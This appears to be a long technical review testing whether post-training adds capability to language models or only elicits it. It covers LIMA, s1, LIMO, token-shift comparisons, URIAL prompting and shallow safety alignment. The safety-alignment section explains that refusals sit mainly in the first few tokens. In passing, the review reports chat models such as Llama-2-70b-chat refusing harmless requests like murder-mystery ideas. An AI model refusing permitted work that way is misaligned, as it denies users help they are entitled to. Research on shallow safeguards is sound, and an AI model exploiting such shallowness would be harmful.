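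One experiment compared two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, one trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 GSM-8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM-8K test and the other copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the other copy's 0.24% of the time, or on about three of the 1,319 questions. On multi-hop questions GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model, so its preferences aren't always misleading, but they aren't a safe measure of mathematical ability.

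This is a strong objection to the claim that a few examples are enough, but a weaker one to the claim that the ability was already there. Raghavendra and colleagues tested every model without solved examples in the prompt, which puts a base model at a disadvantage. They also did not check how often the base model would find the right answer over many attempts. Better reliability alone could produce much of the curve. If a problem takes four steps and the model gets each one right independently, a rise from 48% to 62% only requires per-step accuracy to rise from 83% to 89%. And as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, a hypothesis about capability must include a target score before a rising curve can refute it.

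### Teaching new facts

Fine-tuning data can also contain information that pretraining could not have supplied. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data of the same Llama-3 model ended, and wrote two questions about each. One asked for a fact directly, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the other required one more step, such as naming that artist's father. They tested the base model and a version already trained on 2,700 older questions, many of which required two steps. Each model was given the events either through fine-tuning on the direct questions and their answers or in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the direct questions and then to the two-step questions.

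| | Base model | After training on older questions |
|---|---|---|
| No news of the events | 8 / 12 | 32 / 27 |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 65 / 37 | 81 / 55 |
| Event in the prompt | 49 / 34 | 86 / 71 |

Fine-tuning did add facts. The models had trained on the direct questions, so their results on those show little more than memorisation. They had not trained on the two-step questions, on which the base model gained 25 points and the other model gained 28.

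Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes a model better at absorbing new knowledge. The fine-tuning results hardly support this, because the trained model's lead over the base model on two-step questions grew only from 15 points to 18 after fine-tuning on the news. The evidence is much stronger when the news event is in the prompt. There the trained model gained 44 points and the base model 22, because the trained model had learned to use facts it was given.

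How the facts were presented also mattered. Training the base model on the news as plain text, as it would have appeared in pretraining, raised its score on two-step questions only from 12% to 16%.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) describes an experiment that varied the share of fine-tuning examples containing facts the model didn't know. The model learned these examples significantly more slowly than examples that matched its existing knowledge. Once it had learned them, it also hallucinated (stated false things as fact) more often, and the increase was linear in the number of new facts it had learned.

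*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews some explanations from later work. Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses it learned for unfamiliar questions in training. If those responses were confident statements of fact, it will guess confidently. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that learning the answer to a new factual question makes a model more likely to produce the words of that answer in unrelated contexts.

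In practice, developers rely on pretraining to give models facts, but fine-tuning can add them too. Adding a hundred facts this way makes the model somewhat less accurate elsewhere, and it would be a poor way to add millions.

### Reasoning from about 1,000 examples

Two papers from early 2025 reported that reasoning needs very little data, although the power law suggests that it needs a lot. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chat version of an Alibaba model, on long worked solutions to hard problems. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems that are easier on average than those of the AIME.

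| | Examples | AIME 2024, before → after | MATH-500, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | 16.5% → 57.1% | 79.4% → 94.8% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | 26.7% → 56.7% | 84.0% → 93.0% |

The same starting model scored 10 points higher on AIME 2024 in one paper than in the other. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 sampled answers per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one greedy answer. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to three of them. The final score for s1 also includes a change at test time, when the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, to make it continue. Without this, it scored 50.0%.

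Ye and colleagues take their result as evidence that reasoning abilities are already latent in pretrained models and only need activating. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents s1 as part of its own work, also concludes that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

The data was too small to teach much mathematics, but it seems to have taught the models how to work through problems. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels of quality and trained a model on each. The model trained on the lowest level wrote answers averaging 230 tokens. The one trained on the highest averaged 5,290 tokens, often checked its own steps, and scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024. By contrast, training on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions lowered the starting model's score from 16.5% to 6.5%. Correct answers also seem to have mattered less than one might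 expect. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 training data to be correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues left the wrong ones in because they wanted the model to learn how to reason.

It is much less certain that *pretraining* supplied the mathematical ability. LIMA started from a base model, but s1 and LIMO started from a chat model that Alibaba had already post-trained and that already solved about 80% of MATH-500. Nobody outside Alibaba can easily tell how much of that ability came from ordinary text and how much from mathematical data in later training stages.

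As a check, Ye and colleagues trained an older Alibaba chat model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on MATH-500, so the small dataset works only on a model that already knows a good deal of mathematics. They attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data. That is plausible, but both models had already been post-trained, so the comparison shows that earlier training matters but not which stage of it.

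The reasoning style also came from other models, so both experiments are distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues used solutions from Google's Gemini, and many of those in LIMO came from DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models. Both groups favoured hard problems. Ye and colleagues dropped those that a smaller Alibaba model could solve in a few attempts, and Muennighoff and colleagues dropped those that the starting model had solved in testing. They did not apply this filter to 384 of their 1,000 examples, which came from datasets they thought didn't need it. By the standard that Li and Liu proposed, a stronger model's solutions to problems like these could have added a capability. Ruling that out requires knowing how often the starting model finds the right answer over many attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues took up to 64 answers per problem from the starting model and used the most common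 one, which never matched s1's performance. But a majority vote can discard a right answer that turns up 5 times in 64, while pass@64 counts a problem as solved if any of the 64 answers is right.

More data may still help. A model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, 16 points above s1. But Muennighoff and colleagues saw no substantial gain when they trained on all 59,000 of their examples instead of the best 1,000. The two experiments used different teachers, so the extra 16 points may come from R1's solutions rather than from the larger number of examples.

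### Learning from wrong examples

If these examples mostly teach a form, their content should be replaceable. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this on OLMo-2-1B, an open base model with 1 billion parameters. They inserted mistakes that the model tended to make, such as multiplying instead of dividing or dropping a step, into the worked solutions in GSM-8K. A program then carried each mistake through to the end of the solution. They produced 361 versions of the training data, including the correct original, by varying the type of mistake, its position, the share of bad examples and whether the final answer was also wrong.

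They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each version, then ran reinforcement learning on the uncorrupted GSM-8K problems, rewarding correct answers. They used GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The scores below are pass@2 on the test set.

| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM-8K solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
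| GSM-8K solutions, all corrupted (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight simple sums, correct | | 60.9% |
| Eight simple sums, wrong | | 69.3% |

Fine-tuning on wrong solutions lowered the model's score considerably, but reinforcement learning then reversed nearly all of the drop. Even the worst of the 360 corrupted versions ended up only 1.8 points below the correct one, and the model's score after fine-tuning had almost no correlation with its final score. Fine-tuning did teach the model the required format, since the model that skipped it did far worse. Eight examples were enough to teach the format, each containing an incorrect sum such as 655 + 115 = 26.

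Eight wrong sums came out 8 points ahead of eight correct ones, which is hard to explain except as luck in the training runs, so the exact ranking of the rows means little. The experiment covers only one small model and one set of easy problems. Still, it shows that a drop from 43.6% to 13.8% after fine-tuning does not necessarily mean the model has lost anything permanently. The corrupted examples had taught it to give wrong answers, and rewarding right ones was enough to undo this.

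With 32 tries per problem, the model that had no fine-tuning before reinforcement learning solved 80.1%, and no other model beat it by as much as 10 points. On a single try, the gap had been as large as 39 points. The eight examples therefore mostly improved reliability. Misra and colleagues describe fine-tuning as providing form and reinforcement learning as providing function. They did not measure how many of these problems the original base model could solve in 32 tries, so it may already have had the function.

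## Comparing base and chat models token by token

Test scores before and after training show how much a model improved, but not how training changed its answers. Comparing the predictions of a base model and its chat version at every token of an answer shows this more directly. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this for three pairs of models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. In each pair, the two models ranked the same next token first at about four in five positions. The researchers took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

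### Ranking the chat model's tokens

The chat model first answers a prompt by greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, the researchers then give the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and check how highly the base model ranks the chat model's next token by probability. The position is unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

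They ran this on 1,000 prompts, of which 800 were ordinary requests and 200 tried to provoke harmful answers. These are the shares of positions in each class, in percent:

| Base model → chat model | Post-training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b → Llama-2-7b-chat | SFT and RLHF | 77.7 | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| Llama-2-7b → Vicuna-7b | SFT | 82.4 | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-7b → Mistral-7b-Instruct | SFT | 82.2 | 12.5 | 5.2 |

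Lin and colleagues found that 92.2% of Llama-2-7b-chat's tokens were among the base model's top three predictions. Their paper gives the share of shifted tokens, meaning those outside the top three, as 5 to 7% in one place and 5 to 8% in another. The correct rounding is 5 to 8%, because the figures in the table in the published 2024 version run from 4.8% to 7.8%.

The tokens that shift most often include "Thank", "Hello", "However", "cannot", "Here" and the first piece of "Remember", which begins a final reminder to the user. The end-of-text marker is first in all three lists, presumably because a base model tends to keep writing after it has answered. Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches the style of an assistant, including safety disclaimers, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

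The lists are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because ranking shifted tokens by frequency favours words that appear in many answers, such as "However". The name of a dog breed or a chemical might appear once in 1,000 answers, so it would never make the list, even if such words made up half of all shifts. Vicuna's list also contains "information", "individuals" and the start of "strategy", which are not obviously matters of style. A better test would count all the shifted positions by type.

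The models' predictions become more similar as the answer goes on. From about the fifth token on, the token the chat model chooses has an average rank below 5 among the base model's predictions, and the base model's probability for it can approach 1 by the end. The KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability, also falls. *What makes Reasoning Models Different* (2025) reports the same decline in disagreement between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. After two paragraphs, the text already written leaves few likely ways to continue, and both models predict the same ones.

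### Chihuahuas and Superman

Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the smallest dog breed. Llama-2-7b-chat thanks the user for asking, names the Chihuahua and gives its weight and length. "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about its size are at unshifted positions. The researchers add that the base model can answer fluently if its text already begins with "Thank you for asking! The".

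That opening contains no information about dogs, yet the base model ranks the right breed above all others. This is good evidence that post-training did not need to teach Llama-2 what the smallest dog is.

Their example about the creators of Superman shows how coarse the three classes are. After the words "two American comic book", the models gave these probabilities to the next token:

| Next token | Base model | Chat model |
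|---|---|---|
| artists | 13.2% | 48.4% |
| writers | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| cre (as in "creators") | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| authors | 6.0% | 2.8% |

The chat model wrote "artists", which the base model ranks third, so the position is classified as marginal. But the chat model almost wrote "writers", which would have made the position unshifted, and both words accurately describe the pair.

Comparing token ranks can also miss a large difference between the models. Suppose an answer depends on ten tokens, and both models rank the right token first each time. If the base model gives each right token a probability of 60% and the chat model gives each 95%, the base model will sample all ten correctly 0.6% of the time and the chat model 60% of the time. This gain would be elicitation, since the base model can already produce the answer, but a rank-based method would count all ten positions as unshifted and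 miss it.

The two models' prompts also differed. Llama-2-7b-chat received its official template, with an instruction to be helpful, safe and honest, while the base model received a plain query-and-answer layout. Some of the shifts, especially in the safety disclaimers, may therefore come from the instruction rather than the training.

### Agreement after steering

A more serious problem is that the base model always continues text that the chat model wrote. If the chat model opens with a good plan, the base model only has to follow it. The method therefore measures how often the base model's predictions match the chat model's once the chat model has set the direction of the answer, not how often the base model would have produced such an answer on its own.

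Take an answer of 300 tokens with 6% of them shifted, which makes 18 shifts. If the base model gives each of the 18 tokens a probability of 1%, the chance that it writes this answer is at most

0.01^18 = 10^−36,

even if it gets the other 282 tokens right every time. The 1% is only an assumption, but a generous assumption doesn't help much. A token ranked fourth or lower can have a probability of at most 25%, so the chance can never be better than 0.25^18, or about one in 69 billion. A base model can agree with 94% of an answer and still have virtually no chance of writing it.

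This doesn't show that the base model lacks the ability either, because almost any long text is improbable. If the chat model gives its own tokens a probability of 90% on average, it will write the same 300-token answer again only about once in 50 trillion samples, even though it can answer the question. Ability depends on the total probability of all the texts that answer the question correctly, including "It's the Chihuahua". Measuring that total requires pass@k on the base model's own answers.

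The shifts matter only if they affect whether the answer is correct, and beginning an answer with "Thank" doesn't affect that. But Lin and colleagues also report that Mistral-7b-Instruct, asked whether Facebook had changed its name, wrongly said it had not, although the base model answered correctly when they prompted it well. The wrong answer began with "No". A base model continuing from "No, Facebook" would probably agree with most of the rest, so the method could count nearly all of a false answer as agreement.

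The same could happen in mathematics, where a solution may depend on one unusual substitution while the rest is routine algebra. Most of the test prompts were ordinary chat requests, and Lin and colleagues write that coding, mathematics and agent work may still need training.

### How often would unrelated models agree?

A figure such as 77.7% also needs a baseline, because much of any answer is predictable. In the Superman answer, the model's tokenizer splits "cartoon" into "cart" and "oon", and any competent model will guess the second piece from the first. Two models from different companies would therefore agree on many tokens, but Lin and colleagues do not report how many.

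Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tried to detect whether one model was a fine-tuned copy of another. They gave both models the same short prompts and measured how often the first output token matched. They argue that no fixed match rate proves a relationship, because unrelated models also match by coincidence. They therefore compared the rate with that of several unrelated control models. They also left out prompts like "To be or not to", which almost every model would continue the same way.

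Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the pairs the test flagged were parent and copy, and it found 80 to 90% of all such pairs. Fine-tuned models clearly stay closer to their parents than to unrelated models. But the test excluded predictable text, which makes up much of chat answers, so it does not show how often models agree by coincidence on those answers.

*Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) compares small models on text that repeats a single token, in cases where the model's most probable next token is a different one. A Pythia model agreed with three separately trained models on 34 to 39% of these next tokens, and with a Pythia trained on a de-duplicated copy of the same text on 64%. Even the same weights stored at two levels of numerical precision agreed on only 71%. This input is very artificial, and unrelated models presumably agree a good deal more often on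 ordinary sentences, which provide much more context.

The 77.7% agreement between Llama-2-7b and its chat version is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models agree on the tokens in chat answers. If they agreed on 40%, shared pretraining would account for nearly two-thirds of the remaining 60 points. If they agreed on 70%, it would account for only about a quarter of the remaining 30. The most informative control might be a much smaller base model that knows far less. If it also agreed with Llama-2-7b-chat on about three-quarters of the tokens, agreement on chat answers would be poor evidence of what the base model knows.

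### The same method on other kinds of training

Another useful control is continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model on more text, usually from a particular field, to add knowledge. *ADEPT* (2025) applies the three classes to continued pretraining, using MMLU as the test. On mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies them to a base model and versions of it trained by SFT and by the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.

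| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training, Llama-2-7b (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Continued pretraining, first setting (*ADEPT*) | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Continued pretraining, second setting (*ADEPT*) | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| SFT on reasoning (*The Imitation Game*) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning (*The Imitation Game*) | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

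Continued pretraining shifted about as few tokens as chat training did, so a low share of shifted tokens doesn't show that training added no knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different models and test prompts, and many MMLU questions may have been unrelated to the new text.

GRPO shifted only two tokens in a thousand, which by the original paper's logic would make it the most superficial training of all. Yet reinforcement learning of this kind has produced some of the largest gains in mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two reasoning models trained from it, using answers that the trained models wrote to AIME 2024 problems. It measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and is also zero when the predictions are identical. The base model and the DAPO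 model had nearly identical predictions at more than 83% of positions, even though DAPO training had greatly improved performance on that exam. For the other model, SimpleRL, the share was over 98%. SFT changed the predictions at a much larger share of positions.

The contrast makes sense because reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts, while the text used in SFT may be unlike anything the model would write. Large changes at only a few tokens fit the view that RLVR elicits existing ability, but RLVR could also have taught the model a few new decisions at crucial points. *ReMiT* (2026) likewise found modest gaps between a base model and its reinforcement-trained version at most tokens and large gaps at a few. One can test whether those few tokens account for the gain by having the trained model supply only them, as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) does with 4 to 4.5%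 of the tokens.

*Nudging* (2024) repeated the comparison on Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b and found that base and chat models disagree mostly where the base model is unsure. The base model's top token had a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of those where the two models disagreed. At such positions, the base model might easily have chosen the chat model's token.

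The Alibaba team found the same tendency for SimpleRL, but DAPO also changed predictions that the base model was confident about. Sampling from the base model would rarely produce the replacement tokens. If RLVR does create capabilities, one would expect to see them at these positions.

On average, the reasoning models also changed most near the start of an answer, as the chat models had, with a smaller rise at the end, where the model formats its result and stops. But single answers showed large differences at scattered points throughout.

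### Safety training and the first few tokens

Safety training shows most clearly that base and chat models differ mainly in the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

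The researchers then wrote the start of a refusal for the base models and let them continue. GPT-4 judged how many of the answers were harmful:

| Start of the answer | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without help, the chat versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Five words therefore made a base model look about as safe as its chat version. This is unsurprising, since text that begins with an apology and a refusal seldom goes on to comply.

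Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between base and chat models along harmful answers that a third model had written. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Lin and colleagues had found a similar decline along the chat model's own answers, but there the chat model might have caused it by steering the text. Qi and colleagues found the decline even though neither of the models they compared had written the answers. After enough tokens, the text so far seems to determine the next token more than the safety training does, whichever model is writing.

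They attribute this to the training. People who write example answers for SFT rarely write one that starts to comply and then refuses. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the reward does little to change what would come after one.

Safety training can affect tokens later in a response if developers design it to. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that proceeds in stages. Between the 20th and the 100th token of unsafe answers, the staged version suppressed tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. The shallow pattern is thus a property of common training recipes and not of post-training in general.

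Similar outputs can also hide differences inside a model. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the model's internal state at that point. The longer the answer had run, the more easily they could tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The signal was weak at the answer's ordinary tokens, so a comparison of next-token predictions there could easily miss it.

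Base models also refuse some requests without any safety training. A discussion of the LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* includes a test of Pythia 12b, a base model whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT. With only a bare user/assistant template, it refused 13% of harmful requests. With Vicuna's system prompt, it refused all of them, though its output was otherwise often nonsense.

Both this test and the refusal openings of Qi and colleagues show that a base model can produce the words of a refusal before safety training, given a little text in front of the answer. They do not show that it can tell which requests to refuse, because a model that refused every request would also score 100% on this test. Lin and colleagues applied the same idea to helpful answers, replacing post-training entirely with a prompt called URIAL.

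## Turning a base model into an assistant by prompting alone

URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment) is a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that goes in front of every request to a base model. Lin and colleagues wrote it to find out how good an assistant a base model can be without changing its weights. A prompt this short can hold very little knowledge, so a base model that answers well with URIAL must already have had nearly all the knowledge it needed.

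### How base models fail without help

Lin and colleagues describe four common failures when a base model gets a bare request. The model may repeat the question, make up further questions, add background without answering, or answer in a rambling or unhelpful way. This has not changed much in newer models. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows Ministral 3 3B, a recent base model from Mistral, continuing an instruction as if it were any other text.

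Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a base model's output. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) covers 120 base models and their post-trained versions on decision-making tasks. When the prompt ended in a half-finished structured record, the base models put about 90% of their probability on the tokens for the possible decisions. With a looser ending, the figure fell below 10%.

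### What the prompt contains

Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with three simpler ways of prompting. The first is a template that labels the request "Query" and leaves a space after "Answer", which marks where the question ends. The second is few-shot prompting with plain answers, such as a list beginning "Solar energy, wind energy" for a question about types of renewable energy. The third searches a collection of 800,000 requests and responses for those most similar to the new request and uses them as the examples. This is slower because the model has to process a different prompt each time.

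URIAL uses the same three examples for every request. It differs from ordinary few-shot prompting in two ways:

- It opens with a preamble, adapted from the one Meta wrote for Llama-2-chat. This explains the layout, describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, asks for detailed answers in an engaging tone, and allows the model to decline controversial requests.
- The example answers have the style of ChatGPT. They open with a greeting, often give a numbered list with a topic and some details for each item, and close with a friendly summary or an offer of more help.

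In one example, the user asks about renewable energy, and in another, how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights. In the third, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The assistant sympathises, declines, and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft.

### URIAL against chat models

The researchers tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions from nine existing datasets. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200, which tried to provoke harmful responses, on safety. These are some of the scores for the base model Llama-2-7b:

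| Prompt | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Retrieved examples | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |

Prompting with three fixed examples in the right style gave a higher average score than prompting with examples retrieved for their similarity to the request. But more than half of the difference came from safety, probably because the retrieved examples included few refusals.

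The next table compares URIAL on three base models with the chat versions of those models.

| Model | Helpful | Clear | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b with URIAL | 4.57 | 4.89 | 4.50 | 4.18 | 4.74 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
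| Mistral-7b-Instruct | 4.36 | 4.87 | 4.29 | 3.89 | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b with URIAL | 4.72 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.30 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

URIAL beat Mistral-7b-Instruct on every aspect and Llama-2-70b-chat on every aspect except safety. On the weaker Llama-2-7b, it lost almost entirely because of safety. Without the safety scores, the two averages would be 4.34 and 4.36.

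People also compared pairs of answers to 100 of the requests. They preferred URIAL's answer 16.5% of the time and Llama-2-70b-chat's 8.4% of the time, and judged the rest ties. URIAL's lead is small, but matching the chat model would be enough to support the view that post-training elicits capability rather than adding it.

The scoring is the weak point. The researchers copied ChatGPT's style, and models from the same company then did the grading. The grades could also be lenient. In one of the researchers' own examples, Llama-2-70b with URIAL was asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery and listed ten ideas. In six of them, the killer turns out to be someone previously thought to be dead, a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 gave the answer 5 out of 5 for helpfulness and praised the "unique ideas".

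Llama-2-70b-chat scored 1 out of 5 on the same request because it refused to discuss murder mysteries. Some of URIAL's advantage therefore comes from chat models refusing too much. The researchers used the developers' recommended system prompts, which may have made the problem worse.

Lin and colleagues also suspect that post-training makes models forget things. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) offers some support, since base models generally did better than their chat versions on its tests of specialist knowledge. The losses were largest for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Such losses can mean that the knowledge has become harder to reach, as with GPT-3's reading-comprehension scores.

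### A harder benchmark and newer models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of 80 difficult questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores every answer from 1 to 10. They compared nine base models prompted with URIAL, including the GPT-4 base model, with the developers' chat versions. Some of the scores come from the URIAL team's published results. The table shows six of the nine models.

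| Model | First question: URIAL | First question: chat version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first question only with Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, the two base models it had also won with in the original paper. It lost on the follow-up question with all nine models. Its wins seem partly due to weak chat models. From the first version of Mistral-7B to the second, the chat model's score on the first question rose from 7.31 to 8.06, while the base model's score with URIAL fell.

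GPT-4's results are the strangest. With URIAL, its base model averaged 5.93 on humanities questions, while Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model, averaged 8.08. Each category has only ten questions, so luck may play a part, but GPT-4's base model surely knows more history than Llama-2-7B. In OpenAI's exam comparison, the base model matched the post-trained GPT-4 when its prompt contained solved questions from a similar exam. The low URIAL score therefore applies only to this base model with this prompt, and another prompt might well have done better.

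If a base model answers well after seeing three examples on unrelated topics, it already had the ability, but a bad answer may only mean that the prompt didn't suit that model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples vary between base models, and Lin's group chose theirs before most of these models existed.

The prompt was partly responsible for the weak follow-up answers, because all three URIAL examples are single exchanges and don't show how to continue a conversation. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges with GPT-4o's help, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. In a separate test, they kept the original examples and added three two-turn examples from another dataset under a separate heading. The score was then 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the chat version. More than half of the gap therefore came from missing examples, and the rest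 remains unexplained. LIMA's failures in conversation similarly shrank after its team added 30 dialogues.

### What the examples do

Much of URIAL's effect came from how the researchers picked tokens. They used greedy decoding with a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on MT-Bench's first-turn questions, against 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the chat version. At higher temperatures the base model got much worse, while the chat version hardly changed. Post-training had made the model more reliable by making good answers likely enough that random sampling still produced them.

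Zhao and colleagues then took the examples apart. The table gives scores on the first question.

| Content of the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| URIAL's questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| URIAL's answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers to a different kind of question | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

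Nearly all of the prompt's effect came from the example answers. Matching them to their questions added almost nothing, though pairing them with the wrong questions hurt performance a lot. URIAL's preamble made no clear difference either. The model seems to pick up from the examples what an answer looks like, and it can already connect answers to questions.

If that is right, more examples should soon stop helping. The researchers put up to 50 examples in the prompt for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 for Llama-3.1-8B, and scores on MT-Bench's first questions levelled off after 10 to 30. They also tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, kept the best, then looked for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.81, still below the chat version's 8.27. Because they chose the examples by MT-Bench score, some of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

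The same examples can also be used for fine-tuning. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, fine-tuning and prompting gave almost identical scores on the first question with 3 to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best result from a prompt with 20 to 30. This is good evidence for elicitation on single questions, since an unchanged model did as well as one trained on a hundred times as many examples. But fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions, even though its examples were also single exchanges. Adding examples to the prompt made the answers to follow-ups worse, apparently because the model copied the examples' format too closely.

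### Training that never mentions following instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and fine-tuned base models on LIMA's responses alone, without the instructions. They also fine-tuned models on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title. An automated judge then compared each model's answers to general requests with those of the same base model fine-tuned on the full LIMA data. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

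| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on responses alone can't teach a model which response goes with which request, yet a model trained this way won 43% of its comparisons. A model trained on poems could explain in prose how US states got their names. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered nearly everything with a chess game, perhaps because games begin in so few ways that it learned the opening moves too firmly.

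Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models already match responses to requests by measuring how often a model gives the right response a higher probability than a good response to some other request. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before any fine-tuning and 77.4% after it. The test is fairly easy, because a tiramisu recipe shares more words with a request for tiramisu than a travel plan does. The result shows that the base model can usually tell which response fits, but it is weaker evidence that the model could write one.

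Their last experiment involved no training at all. They wrote three rules by hand and combined them with Llama-2-7B's predictions at every token:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

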